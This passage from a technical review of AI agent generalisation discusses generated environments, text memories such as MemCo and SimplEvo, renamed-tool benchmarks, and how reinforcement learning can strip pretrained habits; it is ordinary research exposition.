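The agent trained in the original ALFWorld already did better on the held-out part than on the familiar part, so there was no generalisation gap to close.

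A contract can also force the agent to gather information. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a contract rejects the agent's code until the agent has run the tests. This makes sense because the test results depend on the code the agent has just written.

#### Building new environments

*Agent-World* takes the opposite approach and builds environments from scratch. The researchers collected descriptions of real online services, tools and software products, then had an agent search the web for matching data and turn it into databases. A second agent wrote tools for using each database and tests for those tools. The researchers kept a tool if it ran and passed more than half of its tests. This produced 1,978 environments with 19,822 tools.

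To make one kind of task, a program picks tools one after another at random, favouring steps where one tool needs another's output. A language model checks and tidies the sequence, the program runs it to get an answer, and the model writes a question with that answer. The question must not name any tool, so the agent has to work out which ones it needs. Between rounds of training, the system tests the agent on new tasks and creates more of the kind that the agent fails.

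The resulting 8B and 14B models did better across 23 benchmarks than other models trained on generated environments. The benchmarks differ from the training environments, so the result is good evidence of general skill with tools. But going from a few environments to almost 2,000 adds new data and kinds of task as well as new names and layouts, so the improvement doesn't show how much of the benefit came from making memorisation harder.

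### Memories stored as text

An agent that keeps written notes can also become dependent on its training layouts without any change to its weights. *MemCo* (Liao, Liu et al., 2026) compared several memory systems in ALFWorld, using Qwen3-32B. Without a memory, the model succeeded in about 80% of tasks on both familiar and held-out layouts. With A-Mem, it succeeded in 81.8% on familiar layouts and 77.4% on held-out ones. The differences are small, but they are in the direction expected from memorisation.

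MemCo separates notes about a particular place, such as where the kettle is, from general procedures, such as filling the kettle before heating it. On held-out layouts, an agent succeeded 89.6% of the time with only the notes about places, 97.1% with only the general procedures, and 97.9% with both.

In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons*, Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea, called SimplEvo, with the language model GPT-6-Astra controlling simulated robot arms. After each training episode, the model rewrote a limited set of notes about what had worked and what had gone wrong. The notes stayed fixed during the test. The table gives success rates on 15 tasks, where a "seen" layout is one that came up in training.

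| Agent | Seen layouts | Unseen layouts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra without practice notes | 73.8% | 63.1% |
| The same, with robot controller π0.5 | 77.2% | 69.6% |
| The same, with robot controller InternW0-Δ | 74.5% | 71.7% |
| SimplEvo | 83.1% | 87.5% |

The agent in the first row probably did worse on the unseen layouts because they were harder, not because it had memorised the seen ones. It had not practised on the seen layouts and had only a short description of the task, written from one demonstration and containing no coordinates. If the unseen layouts were harder, SimplEvo's result is more impressive. The robot's movements also suggest that SimplEvo wasn't replaying old positions. In a typical successful episode, only 11% of the positions it moved the arms to were within a centimetre of any position in its notes.

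A second set of tests compared standard scenes with scenes that had random backgrounds, lighting and objects. GPT-6-Astra without practice scored 4 percentage points lower in the random scenes, which roughly indicates how much harder they were. Three controllers trained on examples from the benchmark dropped by 14, 15 and 34 points. Yao and colleagues found no drop for SimplEvo, which had practised on both kinds of scene.

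### Whether pretraining is enough

These results support the view that pretraining gives an agent much of the general knowledge that a small network would need thousands of layouts to learn. In the renamed computer networks, the prompted language model also handled addresses on which most of the trained agents failed. Pretraining can help with exploration too, because a language model can usually use a search result from the beginning, while an agent trained from scratch may stop inspecting boxes before it learns to use what it sees.

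But the knowledge is most useful when names have their usual meaning. When Tajdini and colleagues swapped the names of WebShop's "search" and "click" actions, an agent that saw those names scored zero, even after training for consistency. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) removes meaningful tool names and sometimes changes what the tools do during the test. Even the strongest agents often struggled to adapt, and giving them more time to reason didn't solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues tested 21 models and found that size alone did not eliminate the performance gaps caused by misleading tool descriptions and failed calls.

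Habits from pretraining can also be hard to replace with reinforcement learning. In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026), one agent learned to edit files with ordinary shell commands, which are common in pretraining text, and another with a single less familiar tool. The first averaged 54.4% on the test tasks and the second 48.6%. Even after training, the program couldn't parse 11.7% of the second agent's responses.

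Training in a fixed environment may remove an agent's pretrained habits if they reduce its reward. Suppose a language model inspects box 1 first in 99% of episodes, and the prize is always there. By the formula from the box example, the push against inspection is $0.99 \times 0.01$, about 25 times weaker than for an agent that inspects half the time. With eight attempts per task, every attempt would inspect in 92% of groups ($0.99^8$), so GRPO would have no attempt without inspection to compare them with and would leave the habit unchanged. In the other 8%, at least one attempt would skip the inspection and earn one more point, and training would make skipping more likely.
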